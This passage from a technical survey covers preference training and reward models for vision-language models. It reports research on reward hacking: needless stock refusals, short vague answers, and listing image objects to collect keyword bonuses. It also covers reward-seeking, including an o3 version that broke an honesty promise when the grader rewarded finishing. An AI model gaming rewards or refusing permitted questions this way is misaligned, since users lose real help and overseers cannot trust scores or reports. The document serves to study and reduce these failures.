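Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. If training has raised the log-probability of response A by 3 and lowered that of B by 2, A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 0.5, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.62.

DPO needs no new responses during training, so it is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute. But the pairs are fixed, so they may not include mistakes that the policy starts to make later. The loss also depends only on how much the preferred response's log-probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. If the first fell by 5 and the second by 10, the loss would go down even though the preferred response had become less likely.

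### Preferences that ignore the image

Both responses in a DPO pair share the same image, so the loss can fall even if training changes the model's preferences according to the words alone, in which case $h$ depends only on the question and the response. Suppose the rejected descriptions in a dataset tend to mention more people than the preferred ones. The model can fit many of the labels by favoring descriptions that mention fewer people, without learning to check whether anyone is in the photograph.

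Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested for this by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with their images and once without. On MMHal-Bench, the version trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better, so the images in the preference data contributed almost nothing to the result on this test.

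Their method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes:

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(h(I,q,y_w)-h(I',q,y_w)\big)$$

Here $I'$ is the image cropped so that much of the relevant information is lost. If the model's learned preference depends only on text, both implicit rewards are equal and the loss stays at 0.69. To lower the loss, the model must favour the response more strongly when it has the full image. A third term, the anchor, discourages the model from making the preferred response less likely than it was under the reference model.

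| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench responses with a hallucination | Object HalBench responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

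The image comparison accounts for more of the gain than the anchor. Removing the image comparison raises Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 40.3%, while removing the anchor raises it to 34.3%. When Wang and colleagues used unrelated pictures instead of crops as the rejected images, the rate was 40.7%, presumably because an unrelated picture is too easy to tell apart from the original.

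Some of Bunny's improvement may come from describing less of each image. On a third benchmark, AMBER, the share of real objects that it mentioned fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. LLaVA's hallucinations decreased without a drop in this share. The added loss rewards sensitivity to missing visual information in general, but it does not check that the model used the part of the image that supports a particular statement.

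### Ranking responses by measured error

In *PerPO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call the same problem image-unconditional reward hacking, in which a model satisfies preferences about text without using the visual input. They train on tasks where a program can measure how wrong each response is. The model produces 20 responses to each prompt, and the program scores boxes by their overlap with the true box and transcriptions by their edit distance from the true text.

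PerPO then learns from the whole ranked list, whereas DPO would use only one pair. It compares every better response with every worse one and gives more weight to pairs with larger gaps in score. At the setting that worked best, the weight grew with the square root of the gap, so a gap of 0.64 counted twice as much as a gap of 0.16.

On RefCOCO+, a test of locating objects from descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 45.8 before preference training, 53.3 after DPO and 57.3 after PerPO. The effect on hallucination was less consistent. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 54% of its MMHal-Bench responses before training, 62% after DPO and 57% after PerPO. For the newer LLaVA-OneVision, the rate fell from 41% to 39% after DPO and 37% after PerPO.

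Zhu and colleagues also compared the methods with and without image input. PerPO's advantage over DPO was larger with the image, and they conclude that PerPO depends more on visual information. This evidence is indirect, and one of the two tests required locating an object, which a model can hardly do without seeing the image. Their DPO baseline also used pairs chosen by measured error, so the comparison tests the ranked list and its weights, not whether measured error prevents the problem better than human preferences do.

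### Scores and written critiques

A reward model can also explain its judgement. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output only a score or a choice, from generative ones, which also write a justification. For the photograph of the dog, a generative model might note that the bicycle is parked and nobody is riding it before it chooses response A. Developers can read this reasoning, but the model has to generate text for every judgement. MM-RLHF's reward model also writes a critique before scoring.

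*MSRL* (2026) trains a generative reward model with reinforcement learning, first on text preferences, which are much easier to obtain, and later on multi-modal ones. The developers report that the early stages teach the model to reason about quality, so the last stage needs far less multi-modal data.

Discriminative models have improved too. Yang, Ma and colleagues (*You Only Judge Once*, 2026) built one from a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model and a small scoring network. It reads all the candidate responses together and scores them in a single pass. They report that it outperformed larger reward models of both kinds on six benchmarks. When they used it as the reward in GRPO, training was more stable and the policies wrote much better open-ended answers than with a reward model that scored one response at a time.

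*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same network. Its discriminative model is a probe, a single linear layer that reads the internal state of a frozen Qwen3-VL model. The probe learns to score a web caption above a copy with one fact changed, such as a fence's colour from red to blue, and needs no human preference labels. On MMRB2, a successor to the benchmark Multimodal RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter version chose the better response 59.9% of the time. The same Qwen3-VL model reached 64.6% when it wrote out its judgements, but it had to judge each pair twice, once in each order. The probe had only a few thousand trainable parameters, so a fully trained scoring model might close the gap.

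### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for reward models consist of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. A reward model's score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing gives 50%. VL-RewardBench covers general instructions, hallucination and reasoning. Multimodal RewardBench uses expert judgements on correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual questions.

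The next table shows the VL-RewardBench accuracy that *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports for three reward models with 7 billion parameters, along with the accuracy of the largest probe.

| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Mean of the three | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 65.8 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 73.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
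| MM-RLHF-Reward | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B probe (Li and colleagues) | 47.5 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 72.4 |

Skywork and IXC have almost the same mean, but each beats the other by more than 14 points in one category. The probe does well across all pairs but is below chance on general instructions. MM-RLHF-Reward writes critiques and has the lowest overall accuracy, but the models differ in their training data and base networks, so we can't tell from the table whether critiques help. Li and colleagues quote 65.8% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but both models date from 2024 and don't represent current commercial systems well.

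A high score can also have an irrelevant cause. On Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter probe scored 70.8% overall and the 8-billion-parameter probe 65.9%. Most of this difference came from the safety and bias category, where the smaller probe scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%. Li and colleagues traced these results to response length, which the two probes happened to weigh in opposite directions. The smaller probe's near-perfect safety score therefore did not show that it could recognise unsafe responses. On the five categories without this problem, the larger probe scored higher, at 65.8% against 60.2%.

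Video benchmarks have had other weaknesses. According to *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026), responses in two earlier benchmarks averaged only 133 and 104 tokens, while current models often reason at length before they answer. Many judges also favour a response because of its position in the prompt, and a single judgement doesn't reveal this bias. The paper's new benchmark uses responses averaging 1,143 tokens and takes a majority vote over repeated judgements.

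### Accuracy when a policy optimises the score

Benchmark pairs are fixed, but training shifts a policy's responses towards those that score higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are less reliable.

Suppose a reward model overrates descriptions that end with a confident summary, and one description in a hundred ends that way. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a description, so the flaw can lower benchmark accuracy by at most two percentage points. A policy trained on the reward model's scores could still learn to end every description with a confident summary. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run in which scores from the reward model UnifiedReward kept rising while the images became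 unnaturally dark.

Reward models with similar overall accuracy can also differ in what they reward. Li and colleagues trained two probes on separate parts of the same caption data, split by how easily an image-text matching model could detect the changed fact. The probes scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. But on VL-RewardBench, one reached 72.0% on hallucination and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other reached 78.4% and 56.8%. Training a policy with one probe would therefore create different incentives from training it with the other.

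The researchers then used reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a policy, a method called best-of-N. The original probes did not reduce hallucination in captions. A probe retrained on the policy's own successes and failures lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image by 5.1 points, compared with the policy's default answers. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, lower than the 66.9% and 68.2% of the original 2- and 8-billion-parameter probes. The researchers used the same object-checking method to label the caption pairs and measure the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

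Benchmark accuracy can still be informative in some settings. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that generative judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated above 0.9 with best-of-N results on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with checkable answers. Their own counterexamples involve small linear probes and mostly concern captions.

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so it is a milder test than training. In one round of DPO on the policy's own responses, pairs chosen by a probe lowered the share of captions that mention absent objects from 44.6% to 39.0%. Randomly chosen pairs lowered it to 41.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the reward model's choices. Li and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on samples from the policy that will use it. Developers would need to repeat that test during reinforcement learning, because each update changes the responses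 the reward model scores.

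## How models exploit imperfect rewards

The detector that drew boxes for absent objects and the model that answered "a correct number between 0 and 10" both earned reward without doing the task. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to what the reward leaves out. They group exploits by target. Some inflate surface features such as length, and others skip the image and make up the reasoning. More capable models may exploit a particular judge's biases or tamper with the tests and tools that produce the score.

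Developers usually find these exploits by accident, in runs where several things changed at once. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced them deliberately, varying the reward, model size and training algorithm.

### Three rewards for one decision

The main task is to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, labelled each question as benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference response. This response was a normal answer for benign questions, a short refusal for risky ones, and an answer followed by a brief safety note for ambiguous ones.

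Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on mostly benign questions. It then trained with GRPO on 415 benign and 234 risky questions, with eight responses per group and a KL weight of 0.04. The researchers compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward depends on the risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".
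- The answer-aware reward also counts how many words of the reference response appear in the model's response.
- The evidence-aware reward adds a check on whether the response mentions what the image shows.

The first two give these scores for the decision itself. The answer-aware scores include their weight of one half in the total.

| Question | Outcome-only, refuse | Outcome-only, answer | Answer-aware, refuse | Answer-aware, answer |
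|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3.0 | -3.0 | 1.0 | -1.25 |
| Benign | -1.5 | 1.5 | -0.75 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2.0 | 0.5 | -0.1 | 0.25 |

Yao and colleagues deliberately designed the outcome-only reward to favour refusal. A model still gets the highest total by refusing every risky question and answering every benign one, so the problem arises when the model is unsure whether a question is risky. If a question has probability $p$ of being risky, refusing earns $3p-1.5(1-p)$ on average, and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing is therefore better whenever $p$ exceeds one third. On the training set, where 36% of the questions are risky, a model that refused everything would average 0.12 and one that answered everything would average -0.12.

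A model can also raise its reward by answering briefly and vaguely. All three rewards subtract 0.01 per word and add 0.1 to responses longer than five words. Under the outcome-only reward, a six-word answer to a benign question therefore scores 1.54 regardless of its content, while a careful 100-word answer scores 0.60.

The answer-aware reward makes such answers less profitable. If $c$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, it adds

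$$k=3\sqrt{c}$$

Suppose the prompt is a picture of a kitchen with a question about what to cook, and the reference contains 40 different words. An answer that shares ten of those words gets 1.5 from this term. A refusal that shares one gets 0.47, and it also loses 0.75 for refusing a benign question. But the term ignores word order and meaning, so "add the eggs" and "never add the eggs" can score alike.

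### Measuring the exploitation

To check whether a higher reward meant a better response, Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge whether each response was reward hacking, given the image, the question, the risk label and the reference. Under the judge's instructions, reward hacking includes needless refusals, stock refusal phrases, generic or irrelevant answers, and responses that look safe but don't help, but not correct refusals of risky questions.

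The reward hacking rate is the share of responses that the judge labels this way. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only over questions where the training reward scores the new response above the SFT model's response. An invented test with 100 questions shows the difference:

| | Hacking | Not hacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward higher than for the SFT response | 24 | 36 | 60 |
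| Reward the same or lower | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The reward hacking rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%, and the newly rewarded failure rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Here the responses that gained reward are more likely to be hacks than the rest, which suggests that the reward is encouraging the model to hack. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in the 2- and 32-billion-parameter models, under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward.

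They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The newly rewarded failure rate can't establish that by itself, because it doesn't account for whether the SFT response was already a hack. In the invented test, the rate would still be 40% if the SFT model had also failed on all 24 questions and training had only increased the reward those failures received.

The other two measures compare the responses directly. The judge scores both the SFT response and the new response from 0 to 10. The reward-oracle gap is the average change in this score ("oracle" is the paper's word for the judge), and the worse rate is the share of questions on which the score fell. The average change can be positive even when many responses got worse. If 40 of the 100 responses improve by two points, 26 get worse by two points and 34 stay the same, the gap is +0.28 and the worse rate is 26%.

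### Larger models and better rewards

The table gives the reward hacking rate on 320 test questions with clear labels. In the last row, training and testing also include ambiguous questions.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, with keyword checks | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
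| Answer-aware, with ambiguous questions | 30.6% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Larger models hacked the reward less often, and so did models trained with the answer-aware reward instead of the outcome-only one. The 4-billion-parameter model with the answer-aware reward hacked slightly less often than the 32-billion-parameter model with the outcome-only reward. Most of the benefit of size had appeared by 8 billion parameters. With the outcome-only reward, going from 8 billion to 32 billion reduced hacking by about three responses out of 320.

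The direct comparison with the SFT model is less encouraging. Under the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 points at 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 at 32 billion, where 54.9% of the responses got worse. The answer-aware reward produced a positive average at every size:

| Answer-aware reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.21 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
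| Responses that got worse | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter model had the lowest hacking rate on the safety questions. Its responses improved on average after reinforcement learning, but 26.4% of them still got worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

Some of these declines may be noise. Any fall in score, however small, counts towards the worse rate. The SFT response also always came first in the judge's input, labelled as the baseline, so position bias may have affected the scores. Comparing two samples from the same SFT model would show how often the score falls without any change to the model, and so how much of the 26.4% to attribute to training.

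Adding ambiguous questions to the test set raised the hacking rate in every comparison that Yao and colleagues report. With the outcome-only reward, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The mixed test set has 512 questions, 182 of them ambiguous. If the 2-billion-parameter model's rate on clear questions stayed the same, it hacked on about 58% of the ambiguous ones.

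Yao and colleagues attribute this to blind spots in rewards near the boundary between safe and unsafe. For the outcome-only reward, the result follows almost directly from the scoring, because refusing an ambiguous question earns 2.0 and answering it earns 0.5, even though the reference response is an answer. The answer-aware reward gives more for answering, yet hacking rates under it also rose by 3 to 5 points, which is better evidence that ambiguity itself causes hacking.

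All of these rates depend on one judge model from the same family as the policies. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check its decisions against large-scale human labels. They also tested policies from only that family. A small model may give a generic answer because it cannot do better, and that answer would count as hacking under the judge's criteria.

Training on text problems with exact answers avoids the need for a judge. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The training reward approached 0.9 (out of 1) within about 50 steps. On a separate test without the loophole, performance peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. This run, like Yao's experiments,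 used a KL penalty. It did not prevent the exploit, but it was weak, with a weight of 0.001.

Deng and colleagues slowed the exploit by restricting how the parameters could change. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. With this restriction, true performance was between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. The method needs clean examples, and they tested it on one text model and one kind of loophole.

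With images, a reward can also rise with little change in accuracy. When Yao and colleagues trained a model on chart questions and rewarded only the format, its reward rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

### Checking for visual evidence

The evidence-aware reward raised the hacking rate at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points, although it was meant to close a gap in the answer-aware reward, which does not use the image.

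For each training image, Qwen3.5-397B had listed the visible objects, people and actions, about 19 entries on average. The reward adds a bonus for mentioning these entries and subtracts a penalty for other words:

$$R_{\text{evidence}}=R_{\text{answer}}+0.75\sqrt{m}-1.6\,u$$

Here $R_{\text{answer}}$ is the answer-aware reward, $m$ is the share of the list that the response mentions, and $u$ is the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. If the list for the kitchen picture has 20 entries, a response that names five of them gains 0.38. If a quarter of the response's content words are in neither text, it loses 0.40.

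Both terms depend only on matching words. A model can collect the bonus by naming a knife, a pan and a table without using them to answer the question. If the list contains "skillet" but not "pan", a response that correctly mentions a pan may be penalised. A response that says the knife is in the sink when it is on the table receives no extra penalty, as long as all the words are on the list. Yao and colleagues think that naming objects in this way became a new shortcut and cancelled some of the benefit of the answer-aware reward.

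In a second version, Qwen3-VL-235B checked each response against the image and the question during training to judge whether its claims were grounded in the image. The reward rose by 1 for a grounded response and by 0.25 for a partly grounded one, and fell by 1 for an ungrounded one. The instructions exclude refusals that only list objects. On chart questions, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward to 8.5% with this check.

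Yao and colleagues conclude that the verifier's reliability decides whether visual evidence helps, and say they changed nothing else. But the tasks also differed, since the keyword check ran on safety questions and the judge ran on charts. A model can respond to a safety question by refusing, which it rarely has reason to do with a chart. The hacking rate before the change was also different, at 25.5% in one case and 10.0% in the other, and only the keyword version had a separate penalty for unsupported words.

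The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, also served as judge in training and evaluation. A policy that learned to write what this judge accepts would score higher on the final test even if its use of the image had not improved. One appendix says the evaluation judge was never called during training, but the main text and the reward definition say it was used for the charts.

The measured effects are also small. On 320 safety questions, a rise of 2.2 percentage points is seven responses, and at rates near 25% the uncertainty from sampling alone is about 5 points either way. The rise appears at all four model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although every size was tested on the same questions. The judge's criteria for hacking don't include invented visual details, so the rates don't directly measure the shortcut that Yao and colleagues propose.

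A model could exploit the keyword formula in obvious ways, and the safety results are consistent with that. The claim that a judge solves the problem has much less support, and the Huawei study of rubric rewards found that a training judge can have loopholes of its own. Researchers could test the claim by running both checks on both tasks and having people, or a model from another family, evaluate the results.

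### Three algorithms under an extreme reward

The update rule might affect how quickly a model finds a loophole. Yao and colleagues compared GRPO with two related methods on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters:

- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses in the group, and does not divide by the standard deviation.
- *DAPO* is the GRPO variant that filters out uniform groups and sets the clip's two limits separately.

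One test used a reward that no developer would choose. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, whether or not the question was risky. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else earned -1. Responses longer than 15 words lost more points.

GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% across the three model sizes (2, 4 and 8 billion parameters), and RLOO's between 67% and 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. Responses to benign questions deteriorated most. At 8 billion parameters, RLOO made 86.1% of them worse, and DAPO 73.9%.

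Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the effect of extreme rewards. Suppose one response in a group of eight uses the winning sentence and earns 5, while the other seven earn -1. RLOO gives the winner an advantage of 6, and GRPO gives it 2.65. If the sentence earned 50, RLOO's advantage would rise to 51, but GRPO's would still be 2.65. Running GRPO without the division would test this explanation directly.

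GRPO was also the slowest of the three to reach a high reward, so its hacking rate may be lower because it had learned less by the time training stopped. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO resists hacking or just learns more slowly, which would be a disadvantage with a sound reward.

The explanation for DAPO is weaker. Yao and colleagues credit its separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they think let larger models keep their responses varied. But the settings they list give a single clipping value of 0.2 and otherwise match GRPO's, including the KL penalty that the original *DAPO* leaves out, so the experiment may have tested only part of the method. They recommend GRPO when a reward is unreliable, but about half of the responses were hacks even with GRPO.

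### From a flawed reward to reward-seeking

A model that learned in training a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that would be more worrying than one that learned a bad habit on a single task, such as refusing too often. Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this strategy reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking in a December 2026 post, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

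A well-known example of reward hacking is a simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points. The boat has no concept of a reward, so it isn't reward-seeking. A coding model might consider faking a test result but solve the problem properly because it expects a grader to notice. That model is reward-seeking but isn't reward hacking, and its good behaviour may depend on whether it expects to be checked.

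Since both kinds of model can behave identically while the grader rewards the right thing, ordinary tests can't distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test that changes what the model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceed as follows:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, from an invented world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and users or developers prefer the opposite.
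2. They train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same task and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

If the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is reward-seeking on that task. The documents have to describe a conflict between the parties' preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it. Following that preference could therefore still have been an attempt to serve the user. Højmark and colleagues didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever it expected the evaluators to want.

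They first checked the method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model promises its supervisor that it will be honest, but later can finish the work only by breaking that promise.

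| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. The model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned would earn reward.

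The researchers also averaged results from 14 coding evaluations of style choices that don't affect whether a program is correct, such as single or double quotation marks. The influence of the grader's preference tended to grow during training. The results changed little when the documents described a conflict between users and developers, or between either of them and an invented EU law.

More direct evidence on whether hacking spreads comes from Højmark and colleagues, who tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. On tasks that were not part of the cheating, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. In this model, training on one kind of exploit went along with a much stronger tendency to follow graders' preferences in general.

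All of these tests used code or text, without images. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested. The late o3 version had none of the safety training that a released model would receive.

The effect may not appear in every model. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training also rewarded programs for passing tests, according to *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a post by one of its developers. One project can't show whether the difference comes from the amount of training, the model or how the test was run, but it is evidence against Meinke's view that models now become reward-seeking fairly generally.

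Training on more varied tasks may favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants can earn reward on every task, while a habit such as refusing earns it only on some. In the simple mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring why a trait becomes more common during training. It also predicts that greater variety, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across tasks. The summary of that work mentions no experiments with images.

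If the prediction is right, it matters for vision-language models, because developers now train them on dozens of kinds of tasks together. However, the refusals in Yao's experiments are not evidence of reward-seeking, since a model with 2 billion parameters can learn to write "I'm sorry" simply because the phrase earned points, as the boat learned to spin. Training copies of those models on conflicting documents about their grader would help distinguish reward-seeking from a habit that training reinforced.

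## Whether training teaches the model to use the image

A correct answer about an image earns the same reward whether the model used the image or only the text. Blind training tests how much this matters. Researchers remove or blank the images during reinforcement learning, keep everything else the same, and measure how much of the usual improvement remains.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They trained it with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,288 questions from Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and tested it on 601 others. They kept the vision encoder frozen, and the reward depended only on the answer. Each question came with the real diagram, a written caption of it, no image, or a plain grey canvas. The table gives averages over three runs.

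| Shown during training | Tested with real diagrams | Tested with grey canvases |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Real diagrams | +23.8 points | +1.9 points |
| Captions | +17.1 points | +2.4 points |
| No image | +13.7 points | +1.5 points |
| Grey canvases | +12.5 points | +1.4 points |

Training on grey canvases produced just over half of the gain from training on real diagrams, and a larger share in a model with 7 billion parameters. That model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 48.3% with real diagrams and to 42.8% with grey canvases, which is 78% of the gain. The 78% estimate comes from one training run with each kind of image, and uncertainty from the choice of test questions alone gives a range of 64% to 92%.

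Some of the blind gain could come from learning to state an answer that the scoring program can find. The untrained 3B model gave no such answer on 104 of the 601 questions. On the other 497, grey canvases produced 51% of the gain from real diagrams, so the answer format doesn't explain most of the blind gain.

### Using an image and learning from images

The last column of the table shows that the blind-trained model's improvement almost disappears when it is tested without diagrams. The model never saw a diagram during reinforcement learning, so it must be using an ability to read them that it already had. Training probably improved the steps that come after reading the diagram, such as choosing a theorem or solving an equation.

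Removing images at test shows whether the model's answers depend on them, while removing them during training shows whether the improvement came from them. Training without any diagrams still produced more than half of the normally trained model's gain. A developer who removed images only at test would miss this, and might conclude from the model's collapsed score on grey canvases that it had learned to read diagrams.

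### What the text alone can teach

In *SEEPHYS PRO*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found blind gains on physics problems too, even though they had tried to select problems that need their images. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to pick about 8,000 problems and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them, once with the real images and once with black ones.

The test has 1,000 problems, each in four versions. The first version is all text. The second moves the structure of the physical system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram. The third also moves the labels and quantities into the diagram, and the fourth puts the whole problem into one image with handwritten text. If training improved the model's use of images, accuracy should rise most on the later versions.

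| Qwen3-VL-4B | All text | All in the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 points |
| Trained with real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 points |
| Trained with black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 points |

Training on black images gave slightly higher scores than training on real ones, on both the text and image versions. The gap between the two versions grew with either kind of training, partly because accuracy rose overall. The model's image score was 65% of its text score before training, 59% after training on real images, and 62% after training on black ones. Neither kind of training made the model better at taking information from a picture, relative to its general ability in physics.

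Xiang and colleagues attribute the blind gains to patterns across many problems. If a problem asks for the current in a circuit that appears only in the diagram, nobody can calculate the answer without seeing the diagram. But from thousands of problems, a model can still learn which formulas go with which wording, what range the answers tend to fall in, and which answer options are usually wrong.

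To test this, the researchers blanked the images and also deleted text from the training questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's best gain on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, was about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted and close to zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, a set of school questions, the gain fell from about 19 points to less than one. This is unsurprising, since a model given neither image nor question has almost nothing to learn from, but it rules out the idea that any training with the same reward and answer format would have raised the scores.

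Real images did help, but much more on some benchmarks than on others. Qwen3-VL-4B gained clearly more from them on PhyX and OlympiadBench, two sets of difficult science problems. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B had mostly learned the answer format, it gained 9.6 points on MathVerse with real images and 3.9 with black ones, but on MMK12 it gained 21.2 and 19.1.

Larger models can also lose accuracy when information moves from text into a picture. GPT-5.4, a commercial model from early 2026, scored 67.4% on the all-text problems and 53.0% on the all-image ones, while 100 secondary-school students scored 54.0% and 56.0%, respectively, on a subset. These scores don't show how training contributed to GPT-5.4's drop.

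### Correcting for guesses

A simple way to judge how much a benchmark depends on its images is to divide a model's accuracy without them by its accuracy with them. This ratio is misleading for multiple-choice questions, because guessing gives a high score in both cases. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level first and call the result blind retention:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

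Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ is accuracy without the image, $a_{\text{image}}$ is accuracy with it, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a model scores 0.30 without images and 0.40 with them on questions with four options, where guessing gives 0.25. The model is 0.05 above chance without images and 0.15 above it with them, so blind retention is 0.33, and two thirds of its accuracy above chance depends on the image. The raw ratio of 0.30 to 0.40 is 0.75, which makes the images seem less important because it includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

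The correction changes the picture for real benchmarks. These figures are for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Benchmark | With images | Without | Chance | Raw ratio | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | -0.03 |
| MathVista, free answers | 50.4% | 11.5% | 0% | 0.23 | 0.23 |

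BLINK and MathVerse have almost the same raw ratio, but the model depends much more on the images in BLINK. Retention becomes unstable when a model is barely above chance even with the image. For BLINK, its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.45. Retention also requires a sensible chance level. On HallusionBench, which has yes-or-no questions, retention is 0.79 if the questions are treated as free-response and -0.26 if chance is set at 50%.

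### Models that barely need their images

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores without images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the normal way on ViRL39K, a public set of visual reasoning questions, and removed the images only for testing. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. Before training, the model averaged 43.0% with images.

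| Training method | Real images | Blank images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

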